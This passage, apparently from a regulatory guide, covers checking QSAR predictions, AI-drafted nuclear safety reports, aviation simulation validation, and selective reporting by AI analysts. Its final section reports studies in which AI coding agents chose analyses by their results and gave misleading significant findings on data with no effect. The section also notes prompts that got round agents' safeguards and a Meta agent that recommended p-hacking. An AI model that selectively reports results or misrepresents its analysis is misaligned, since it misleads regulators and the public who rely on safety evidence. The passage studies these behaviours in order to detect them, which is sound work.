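Expert review helps most when a prediction is indeterminate. Amberg and colleagues report on 519 impurities that the FDA's drug centre analysed in 2016 and 2017. Review changed 61% of the indeterminate predictions to negative and 11% to positive, but it changed only 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive. If 8% of the impurities predicted negative were really mutagens, the review would have missed most of them.

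M7 doesn't specify how experts should reach their judgments, as Honma noted in an earlier review, *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* acknowledges that different experts may classify the same impurity differently. A reviewer should therefore give weight to the test data and chemistry an expert cites, and little to the conclusion alone.

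### Running ten models and filing two

Honma counts more than twenty tools for predicting the Ames test alone, so an applicant who dislikes one prediction can easily get another. Sometimes there is good reason to. The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) notes that the expert review under M7 may draw on another model of the same type if an impurity falls outside the first model's domain. The committee also warns that an extra model may repeat the first one's error.

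Suppose an applicant runs ten models on an impurity and files only the two that give a "safe" result. Each model again misses 20% of mutagens and clears 85% of harmless impurities. If the errors are independent, two models chosen in advance would both clear a mutagen 4% of the time. But the chance that at least two of the ten will clear it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%.

A harmless impurity would almost always get two "safe" results as well, so the two results hardly help to tell them apart. If 17% of such impurities are mutagenic to begin with, the chance that this one is mutagenic depends on what the reviewer knows:

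| What the reviewer knows | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two models chosen in advance both gave "safe" | 1% | 3% |
| The applicant picked two "safe" results from ten, with the other eight unknown | 11% | 7% |
| Exactly two of the ten gave "safe" | Over 99.9% | 39% |

The right-hand column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to describe models that tend to fail on the same substances. Both columns assume that the applicant files whenever it has two "safe" results.

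The two forms in the file could be identical in all three rows, and every statement in them could be true. A reviewer who assumes the applicant chose the models in advance would put the risk at 1 to 3%. If the reviewer saw the other eight results, that estimate would rise to at least 39%, and the impurity would clearly need a test.

The applicant can fix this by disclosing every prediction it obtained for that endpoint, including those from discarded models, with the software version, input and settings for each. It may have good reason to leave some predictions out of its conclusion, for example because the substance is outside a model's domain, but it should set the rule for excluding them before it sees the results. It could also name its two models in advance and report both results, whatever they are.

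Present practice only partly achieves this. ECHA says one valid prediction can be enough, though it advises companies to compare several. It expects an explanation if the predictions they submit disagree, but it can't ask about predictions it hasn't seen. The second edition of OECD's framework added a reporting format for conclusions based on several predictions, which would be a natural place for the full list. In the meantime, a reviewer can run a few free tools that the applicant didn't cite. This takes little time and might well have exposed the applicant in the example, since eight of its ten models had flagged the impurity.

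### What regulators are finding

Some problems that regulators report are more basic than selective reporting. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) runs the country's own version of REACH and completed checks on 13 dossiers in 2025. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* notes that some dossiers lacked proper documentation for their QSAR estimates. The estimates were for vapour pressure (how readily a substance evaporates), not toxicity, and HSE doesn't suggest they were wrong. But without proper documentation, its staff couldn't easily reproduce an estimate or judge whether the model suited the substance.

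ECHA's sixth report on alternatives to animal testing, from June 2026, suggests that read-across deserves more attention from reviewers than QSAR models do. The report covers registrations from 2008 to July 2025. According to *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CIRS, experimental studies made up 31.9% of the information companies provided, read-across 24.4% and QSAR predictions 2.7%. Companies relied on read-across particularly for complex hazards such as harm to reproduction. Their read-across arguments varied widely in quality and often fell short of the legal requirements, in which case ECHA could ask for new tests. ECHA examines only some dossiers in depth, so other weak arguments have probably gone unnoticed.

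The US Environmental Protection Agency wants to end testing on mammals by 2035. In June 2026, it announced 13 additions to its list of alternative methods, the first update since 2021, and invited outsiders to nominate more (EPA, 2026). It will judge nominated methods on their context of use, biological relevance and reliability.

EPA's *List of Alternative Test Methods and Strategies (or New Approach Methodologies)* adds thirteen test guidelines, nearly all for laboratory work on human cells, fish cells, embryos or small invertebrates. A separate table adds computer tools, including TEST, which makes QSAR predictions, and GenRA, which automates read-across. EPA expects most methods on the list to contribute to a wider body of evidence, so a company can't assume that a listed tool will be enough by itself.

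In August, EPA adopted two more approaches. One uses 3D human airway tissue to assess whether surfactants, the active ingredients in soaps and detergents, irritate the lungs. The other uses ordinary arithmetic, with no AI, to estimate the oral toxicity of some pesticide products from the known toxicity and amount of each ingredient. The agency compared this calculation with data on nearly 700 products and found that it reliably identified those with minimal toxicity.

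In June 2026, the European Commission adopted a plan to phase out animal tests. It covers 15 areas, including industrial chemicals, pesticides and medicines (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing*).

### Testing on cells and predicting from structure

Policies on "non-animal methods" group cell tests with AI predictions, but the two provide different kinds of evidence. In a cell test, someone applies the actual substance to living cells and measures what happens, so the result can surprise everyone, including the company. A QSAR model uses only a description of the molecule's structure, so it can't detect an impurity in the sample or a kind of harm missing from its training data.

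Cell tests also miss some hazards. A layer of skin cells can't reveal the harm from a substance that becomes toxic only after the liver processes it, and some substances don't dissolve well enough to test. Cell tests work best when the harm is local. CIRS reports that 89.4% of new studies of skin irritation and corrosion in the EU between 2022 and 2025 used cell or tissue methods. Some accepted approaches combine laboratory results with a prediction. For these, the reviewer should check whether the conclusion holds without the prediction.

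### Are the replacements ready?

The case against animal tests is strong. Bettmann (2026), in *New Approach Methodologies in U.S. Chemical Regulation*, says a two-year cancer study in rodents costs $2 million to $5 million per chemical. He argues that animal results are often hard to reproduce and can be poor predictors of harm to people, particularly for effects on hormones and the developing brain. His employer, PETA Science Consortium International, promotes alternatives to animal testing, but the cost and the biological differences between rats and people are still real problems.

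The Environmental Working Group (EWG), a US non-profit, also wants animal testing to end but objected in January 2026 to how EPA was doing it. EWG accepts that some alternatives work for genetic damage, skin irritation and skin allergy, but considers alternatives unreliable for cancer, immune damage and harm to reproduction or development. It fears that dropping animal tests too soon would let companies sell chemicals with even less safety data than they provide now.

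On present evidence, EWG is right about those harder effects. According to CIRS's summary, ECHA also finds that cancer and the effects of repeated doses remain difficult to assess without animals. The Committee on Mutagenicity cites research that found QSAR models unreliable even for types of genetic damage that the Ames test doesn't measure. A good record of predicting Ames results is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict cancer.

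The faults of animal tests are also a better argument for tests on human cells than for QSAR models. A model trained on rat studies predicts what would happen in a rat. With enough data, it may average out some of the random variation between studies, but it won't correct for any consistent difference between rats and people.

Predictions are still useful where the alternative is no data, especially for deciding which chemicals to test first. A prediction of harm also needs less support than a prediction of safety, because a false alarm usually just leads to an extra test. The OECD makes a similar distinction for Ames models trained on older experiments that omitted some of the bacterial strains now required. A positive prediction from such a model may still be adequate, but a negative one could be wrong for a substance that affects only the omitted strains.

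## Checking AI-written safety analyses and simulations in engineering certification

Regulators who doubt a toxicity prediction can usually ask for a test, but they can rarely test a reactor accident, so they rely heavily on the safety analysis report to describe its underlying calculations accurately. AI tools can now draft parts of these reports in hours. Reviewers must determine whether a draft restates evidence that exists elsewhere or makes missing evidence hard to notice.

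### A 208-page draft in a day

The US Department of Energy authorises experimental reactors on its own sites, while a commercial plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which requires different documents. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by the start-up Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis written for the department's process into licence sections for the NRC. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) uses for studies.

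Gordian produced a 208-page draft of one chapter, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). It searched three existing safety analyses and a set of federal rules for relevant passages, then gave those passages to a language model to write up with citations. Experts had written instructions for each step. Generating the draft took about a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people, but this excludes the time experts spent writing the instructions and the review afterwards.

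The department credits Gordian with "comprehensively" identifying the information still missing for a licence application. Neither its announcement nor the Nuclear News article lists the gaps or explains how anyone checked that the list was complete. Evaluators could test this by deleting some known facts from the source documents and counting how many the tool reports as missing. A department spokesperson said the draft was incomplete because the documents it was based on were preliminary. That is a fair defence of the tool, but it also means the conversion added no safety evidence.

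Gordian did not always distinguish safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a pipe normally runs at 60 to 70 bar and must never exceed 85. A draft that gave 85 as the top of the normal range would remove the safety margin, even though every number in it appears in the source. The expert who reviewed Gordian's actual draft considered it about what one would expect of a "Revision 0" document, or first version.

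### Idaho's test of one chapter

INL gives a much fuller account of a similar test. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft tool to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter describes the plant and outlines the case for its safety. The plant was DOME, an INL facility for testing small reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside.

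The researchers compared the tool with two chatbots on one section, about the plant's major structures. They scored each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Measure | Microsoft's tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Links to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The most serious error was in the leakage limit for the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 psi. Microsoft's tool gave 10,500, which appears in none of the source documents. Both chatbots gave the correct limit.

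The comparison reflects the language models more than Microsoft's software, because government cloud rules restricted the software to GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. The perfect scores also call for some caution. Claude's passage on the shutdown system describes voting by two out of four channels, then lists three channels. The conflict may come from the design documents, but a reviewer should have asked about it, and the study presents the passage as an example of good work.

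INL's safety analysts then read the whole chapter from Microsoft's tool. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, though DOME can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. The chapter gave few other design figures, partly because the tool couldn't read tables or images. It also contained leftover instructions and conversations between the AI agents that wrote it. Reviewers can easily spot this leftover text, but they could miss a plausible wrong number.

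The researchers also varied the tool's search settings. When they accepted less relevant passages, the text included plausible features, such as a secondary control centre, that weren't clearly tied to the source documents. The text left out the wind and snow loads when they accepted only the closest matches. As with other AI analyses, an applicant should therefore keep a record of the settings and any discarded drafts.

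The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time spent writing the document, but nobody timed them finishing it. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) had proposed two checks in their plan for the evaluation, which has the same main title: comparing the AI's version with an approved safety analysis of DOME, and having department staff do a mock review. The case study did neither; it used a new document format, for which no approved example was available, and covered only one chapter.

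The Department of Energy's Gordian announcement also cites a "recent study" for a potential 50% cut in both writing and regulatory review time. That claim matches a projection in the plan. The case study supports the estimate for writing but provides no evidence about review time.

### Gaps that good prose can hide

In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear built a system to draft a safety report for the AGN-201M, a tiny research reactor at Idaho State University, and gave it about 140 documents. To make missing evidence visible, they required the language model to insert a marker wherever it found no evidence on a required topic. The safety report had 53 sections, of which six concerned systems the reactor doesn't have. The system drafted the other 47 in about 90 minutes and left 201 markers in 28 of them.

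Those markers may be the most useful part of the draft because, as Mandelli and colleagues point out, a human author might write around a gap so smoothly that nobody notices it. Their system also compared numbers across sections and found three conflicts, including two different values for the reactor's power, one of them from an outdated limit.

They counted four critical factual errors in the first draft. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium when it is low-enriched, and another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide mixed into polyethylene. In both cases, the search had retrieved general NRC guidance about other reactors. An incorrect sentence could therefore have cited a genuine document, so a reviewer needs to check both that the source exists and that it is about this reactor.

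The system flagged any sentence that bore little resemblance to the retrieved passages. This can catch an invented topic, but it would probably have missed INL's 10,500, because a sentence with one wrong number still closely resembles the correct one. The similarity threshold was also lowest for analyses. A passage had to score 0.40 to count as evidence for a system description, but only 0.20 for the result of an analysis. There may be a technical reason for this, since tables of results don't read like topic headings. But a loosely related passage could then count as evidence for a calculation that nobody has done.

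After the researchers adjusted the instructions and redrafted nine sections, they counted no remaining unsupported claims. But they made the adjustments after seeing the errors, so a first draft for another reactor is likely to have errors of its own.

In all three tests, the AI reorganised existing documents. That is very different from producing new evidence, but the resulting sentences can look alike:

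| Type of statement | Example (invented except for the limit) | What must exist behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Leakage must stay below 5,500 cm³ per second | A design document |
| Prediction | Leakage will be about 3,000 | A calculation and its inputs |
| Measurement | Leakage was 3,100 | A test record for this building |
| Conclusion | An accident would not expose neighbours to an unsafe dose | A dose calculation that uses the leak rate |

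Suppose a draft reads, "The containment limits leakage to 5,500 cm³ per second, which keeps doses to the public within the permitted level." The first half states a requirement as if it were a fact about the building, and the second half depends on a dose calculation that may not exist. Many approved applications contain sentences like this, so a language model can easily write one and an experienced reader may accept it without checking.

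### Tracing one claim to a physical test

A reviewer can check for this by picking an important claim and tracing it back to its source. For example, a safety analysis of a pebble-bed reactor, whose fuel consists of balls that move slowly down through the core, might include the claim "If the coolant escapes, the fuel stays below 1,600°C."

1. Write down the quantity, the limit, and the accident and plant conditions to which the claim applies. If the text is too vague for this, ask the applicant to restate it.
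2. Open the calculation itself, not a summary of it. Check that it gives the same temperature for the same accident and the current version of the design.
3. List the inputs that affect the temperature most, such as the heat still produced after shutdown, and find the source of each. If an input comes from another simulation, trace that one too.
4. Find the physical tests behind each model. Check that they cover the temperatures and pressures of the accident, and ask whether the developer used the same data to build or tune the model.
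5. Have someone change one important input and rerun the calculation. More heat after shutdown should give hotter fuel. If the result doesn't change, something in the chain is disconnected.

Step three can take a while. For the Xe-100, a pebble-bed reactor designed by the company X-energy, the NRC describes a preliminary analysis in which one program simulates how the pebbles flow and passes the result to another that calculates the core physics. A fault in the first program could make the second's results wrong even if the second has no faults of its own. For step four, X-energy plans to use the data from one set of fuel tests only to check its models, not to build them, according to slides in NRIC's *Day 2 PM Presentations* (2026).

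Sometimes a claim's references lead only to another paragraph of the same report, or to a document that cites the report. The claim then has no evidence yet, however many references it has. At an early stage, a missing test may be acceptable if the applicant has committed to doing it. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) records that, in October 2026, staff relied on a preliminary design when they recommended the safety findings needed for a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors in Texas. An operating licence requires the final design.

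### When a simulation replaces a test

Verification checks whether the computer has solved the model's equations correctly, and validation checks whether the model matches reality. A simulation can pass verification but fail validation, for instance if it correctly solves the equations for a wing's strength but assumes the wrong metal.

Aviation authorities have long experience of judging safety analyses and simulations. US and European rules for large aircraft allow a manufacturer to prove a structure's strength by analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure; otherwise, the manufacturer must test it. Seats must either pass crash tests with a dummy on board or be supported by an analysis based on tests of a similar seat. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on such analyses allows a validated computer model to support approval of changes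 to a seat design that has already passed.

The US rule limits the compressive load on the dummy's lower spine to 1,500 pounds. Suppose an applicant simulates a seat by dividing it into small elements, then halves their size twice to verify the solution. The predicted loads are 1,340, 1,370 and 1,377.5 pounds, so the second change is a quarter of the first. If each further halving shrinks the change by the same factor, the prediction will settle at 1,380 pounds. The numerical error in the last simulation is therefore small, about 2.5 pounds.

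For validation, the applicant crash-tests the real seat and measures 1,470 pounds, so the model's error is

1,380 − 1,470 = −90 pounds.

Some of that gap could be due to uncertainty in the comparison. Say the standard uncertainty is 5 pounds from the numerical solution, 40 from inputs such as the stiffness of the cushion, and 30 from the measurement. If these are independent, the combined uncertainty is

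√(5² + 40² + 30²) ≈ 50 pounds.

If the model were right, a gap of 90 pounds would then arise by chance only about 7% of the time, so the model probably underestimates the load. Suppose the applicant changes the seat and the model predicts 1,430 pounds, which seems to pass. If the model is again 90 pounds too low, the true load is 1,520 pounds and the seat fails. The applicant needs to improve the model or test the new seat.

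Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the safety margin. The wing of the Airbus A380 had to carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, and Airbus designed it with almost no strength beyond that. In a 2006 test, the wing broke at about 1.45 times the largest expected load. Airbus's prediction was accurate to within about 3%, but the company still had to strengthen the wing.

An AI model trained to reproduce a simulation's results faster can add its own errors to the simulation's. Agreement to within 2% shows only that the model reproduces the simulation closely. If the simulation is 6% too low, the model could be 8% too low. The applicant should also compare the model with physical measurements and use it only within its applicability domain.

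### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a manufacturer's assumptions passing through certification unchecked, though AI was not involved. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and it did so repeatedly as the pilots struggled to climb.

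Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. That rating made it easier to justify a system that relied on one sensor at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that could cause it. The pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and confusing alerts that a real fault would produce. A more accurate calculation of the aircraft's motion wouldn't have corrected this omission.

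The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the FAA the simulator result.

During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speed and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. A joint review by FAA, NASA and foreign regulators concluded that FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS as one complete system.

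The case is often used as an argument against delegation, because the FAA delegates many findings to the manufacturer's own engineers. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed, and in January 2020 it found the delegation system sound. Delegation may well be unavoidable for something as complicated as an airliner, but it works only if the regulator learns of design changes and tests that went badly. A program that compares numbers across documents, like the one used for the AGN-201M, could have flagged 0.6 degrees in one document and 2.5 in another, but only if it had both. No program can find a simulator result that the applicant withholds.

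### Faster paperwork and what licensing is for

There is a good case for speeding up nuclear licensing. The NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing an application from the reactor company NuScale, according to Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues. NuScale's licensing took seven years and $500 million, according to *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), which contrasts this with the 18 months that a presidential order now requires. The NRC uses AI too, and one of its officials says it has shortened reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

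Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* makes the boldest claim, crediting the company's tool with cutting the permitting process at the reactor developer Aalo Atomics by 92% and saving an estimated $80 million a year. Microsoft doesn't explain how these figures were measured or whether they account for checking the drafts.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that such claims misread the purpose of licensing. In their report, published by the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the technology industry, they treat the documents as a way to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers learn where a design is weak by working out why it is safe, and may not learn this from editing a finished text. Guerra and Khlaaf add that people tend to trust a computer's output, so subtle errors in convincing prose are hard to catch. Checking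 thoroughly enough to find them could take longer than writing the document by hand.

Their evidence on accuracy is now the weakest part of the argument. They cite a test in which leading models answered fewer than half the questions correctly, but it used difficult factual questions and 2024 models. An AI tool that drafts a safety report has the source documents, and INL's comparison suggests that newer models copy facts from them much more reliably. Their argument about understanding doesn't depend on the error rate, because an engineer could sign an error-free report without knowing why the plant is safe.

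Developers say that experts stay in charge. Microsoft told Reuters in July 2025, before the critique appeared, that its tool produces text "for human refinement" (*Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting*, Cyprus Mail, 2025). The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is helping to develop another licensing tool, also said that people do the final validation (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, Axios, 2025). Microsoft also argues that if experts spend less time reconciling thousands of pages, they have more time for judgments about safety.

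Both sides can be right about different parts of the work. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes the struggle that makes a safety case good from the obstacles people have to overcome to write one. Deciding which accidents a plant must survive is part of the useful struggle. Reformatting an approved description of a cooling system is an obstacle, and little is lost if AI does it.

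There is little evidence on whether reviewers of AI drafts keep their understanding. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed the science behind the enthusiasm for using language models in certification. According to Guerra and Khlaaf's summary, they found no study that compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people supervising it.

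A trial could settle much of this by having two teams prepare the same chapter, one from scratch and one from an AI draft with a few deliberate errors. The organisers would time each team until an independent reviewer accepted its chapter, count the errors that remained, and question the engineers about the design. A regulator can already do this questioning by asking the engineer who signed a section to explain, without consulting the document, which assumption would do the most damage if wrong.

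## Detecting selective reporting by AI analysts

Asking the person who signed an analysis to defend it works poorly if an AI chose the analysis and that person doesn't know what other analyses the AI tried. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, look at the results and try again. A company can give one a folder of data and a question and get a statistical report in minutes. The report usually leads with a single result.

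In 2026, several research groups tested whether AI agents choose analyses based on the results those analyses give. The clearest evidence comes from data with no real effect to find.

### Asking for a finding where there is none

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a randomised trial of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. In the prompt, they told the AI agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They did not ask it to cheat, but they invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and told it to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives.

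They gave four agents 100 such datasets each. A single test chosen in advance would be significant in about five of them.

| Agent | Usable reports | Main finding significant | Significant, and the opening gives no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 54% | 19% |

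The last column combines two of their results. It is fairer to the Claude agents because they opened more than half of their significant reports by saying that the finding failed, for example after a correction for multiple tests. A careful reader would not have believed those findings. The most cautious agent still wrote a misleading opening in about one report in five, nearly four times the false positive rate of a single planned test.

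Simulated data might have encouraged unusual behaviour, so the researchers also used data from three published experiments, including a study of a workplace wellness programme. They shuffled the treatment labels in two of the datasets and invented a treatment in the third, so that any effect had to be due to chance. Luna reported a significant main finding in 97% of 102 attempts.

Luna's programs were sound. When the researchers took programs from the same kind of simulated trial and ran them on new data with no effect, the programs gave a significant result only 4 to 6% of the time. The false positives therefore came from how the agent chose the analysis, and a reviewer who checked the code line by line would have found nothing wrong.

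### Telling the agent what to believe

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested AI agents on four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. For each question, the prompts differed only in one paragraph, which stated one of two opposing beliefs. All agents received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and picked one to report.

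The agents' conclusions matched their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

The two groups' estimates were almost the same in the first round and diverged as the agents saw their results. At one point, two agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated its estimate as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its own to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible. An analyst studying a drug's side effects could likewise accept an estimate that shows no harm but look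 for confounding whenever harm appears.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested five framings on AI agents, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. They ran the agents 4,946 times on three datasets and told them exactly which quantity to estimate, which left less room for choice. An AI auditor read each run's full transcript, and a third of the runs failed the checks, including more than half of those with the two framings that encouraged a search. Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most encouraging framings, depending on the dataset.

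The wording of a request also affects whether an agent refuses it. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 640 sessions with two coding agents. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, estimates shifted only modestly under ordinary or directional prompts, but were inflated under explicit prompts that got round the agents' safeguards. A user whose request is refused can therefore reword it to sound more respectable and try again.

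Meta runs an agent that helps its staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers report that the agent recommended p-hacking in "a number of sessions", such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another noticed that removing one date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

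Meta's agent chooses which of the company's tested programs to run, and those programs produce every number in its reports. This protects against invented figures but not against a choice of dates that suits the user. Daley and colleagues show that such choices happen in practice but don't say in how many sessions.

### Agents that resisted

Other experiments found much less bias. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also used the immigration question and ran the agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times under each of three prompts. A prompt that stated an anti-immigration belief hardly changed the average estimates. Another told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. This prompt raised the share of significant negative estimates from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from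 23% to 25% for Codex. Chance could explain both increases.

Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. Under the prompt to select supporting results, it did so in 18 of 20, although its estimates had barely changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code had mostly stopped stating its standards of proof rather than relaxing them. Conclusions that quoted a decision rule from its own plan, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, fell from ten to two. A reviewer can guard against this by applying the planned rule to the table of results before reading the conclusion.

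These estimates are also weak evidence of which result an agent puts first, because Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model that each run fitted. An agent could fit a balanced set of models and still lead with the most favourable one.

Newer models may be harder to sway with a stated belief. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao's immigration experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got much the same result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. But Luna also found something significant in 97 of 99 empty datasets, so a model's resistance to a stated belief is weak evidence that it will resist other kinds of pressure.

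Sonnet 5.5 was similarly inconsistent. The researchers gave it data from a 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It usually declined to choose on that basis, explaining in one run that it had looked at about 30 results and that picking the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence. When they reran it on random parts of the data, it chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not the result was favourable. But it led with a significant finding in 74 of the 100 empty datasets.

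The most encouraging behaviour was in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents six days to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results when experiments failed. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. This is good evidence of honesty in those runs, but there were only five, and the agents were trying to write a paper that could pass conference review, which is a very different goal from selling a product.

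The negative results were also weak. One agent tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. An author of the original paper called this conclusion "a huge leap". In a safety file, a negative result is usually the one the applicant wants. An agent that gives up quickly after small experiments could report that it found no sign of harm, even if it had no intention of favouring the product.

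### How close the experiments come to an applicant's situation

None of these studies used a real approval file. Most used social science data, where analysts have more freedom than in the main analysis of a pivotal trial. If the company locked that analysis before anyone saw the data, the agent has few choices left. The experiments are more relevant to external control groups, subgroup results, searches for side effects and studies of hospital records.

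The request for one compelling finding is probably the closest to what an applicant's staff would write. It sounds reasonable, asks for something defensible and doesn't mention cheating. The Meta sessions come closest to an applicant's incentives, because the users were employees who wanted their own products to succeed. A company that expects a regulator to read its prompts is less likely to encourage p-hacking openly, as one of Bertran and colleagues' framings did, but that framing still gives an idea of what an agent will do if nobody is checking.

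An applicant's agent may also infer which answer the company wants without being told. Its working folder could contain a development plan, a draft label or an investor presentation, all of which assume that the product works. These experiments didn't test this plausible risk directly, though their use of a paragraph stating a belief comes fairly close. A regulator could test it cheaply by running the same agent on the same data with and without the company's background documents.

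### Why reading the report isn't enough

Miao and colleagues had reviewers check the agents' analyses for major errors. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, which described the outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical method in about as much detail as a published paper would. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These reviewers often disagreed, so the majority votes make the analyses look slightly less controversial than they were. But the AI reviewer passed analyses from both sides of each question at similar rates, so poor work on one side doesn't explain the opposing conclusions.

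*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill with methods from the analyst's resistance to pressure for a particular answer. Reviewing a finished report mostly tests skill. As agents become more skilled, their reports will contain fewer errors, and a selectively reported result will be even harder to tell from an honest one.

A reviewer could ask the agent how many tests it ran and correct for that number. Many agents already do this without being told, but the count isn't reliable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

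Even an accurate count of analyses would leave out those the agent would have tried if the early results had looked different. Suppose an agent first analyzes all patients and stops if the drug appears to work, but otherwise analyzes women, men and older patients separately. If the first test succeeds, the agent can truthfully report that it ran one test. The chance of a false positive was still well above 5%, because the agent would have run three more tests if the first had failed.

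### Rerunning the agent on parts of the data

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of what it did before. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a test they call selective replay, which measures how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. It has four steps:

1. Keep the program that produced the reported result, and draw many random subsamples of the data, for instance 200 participants out of 2,000.
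2. Run the program on each subsample. Put a subsample in the "favourable" group if its p-value is no larger than the reported one, and in the "unfavourable" group otherwise.
3. Give subsamples from each group to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and files.
4. Record how often the fresh copies choose the original analysis, meaning the same population, outcome, statistical model and hypothesis, even if they write different code.

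An agent that chose the analysis on its merits should choose it about equally often with favourable and unfavourable subsamples, while one that chose it because the result looked good will choose it more often with favourable ones.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the reported p-value, and let P be the p-value that the same analysis would give on a new dataset if there were no real effect. For an analysis fixed in advance, the chance that P is at most p is simply p. But the regulator sees the analysis only because the agent chose it, so the relevant chance is

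Pr(P ≤ p | chosen) = Pr(P ≤ p) × Pr(chosen | P ≤ p) / Pr(chosen) = p × λ,

where

λ = Pr(chosen | P ≤ p) / Pr(chosen).

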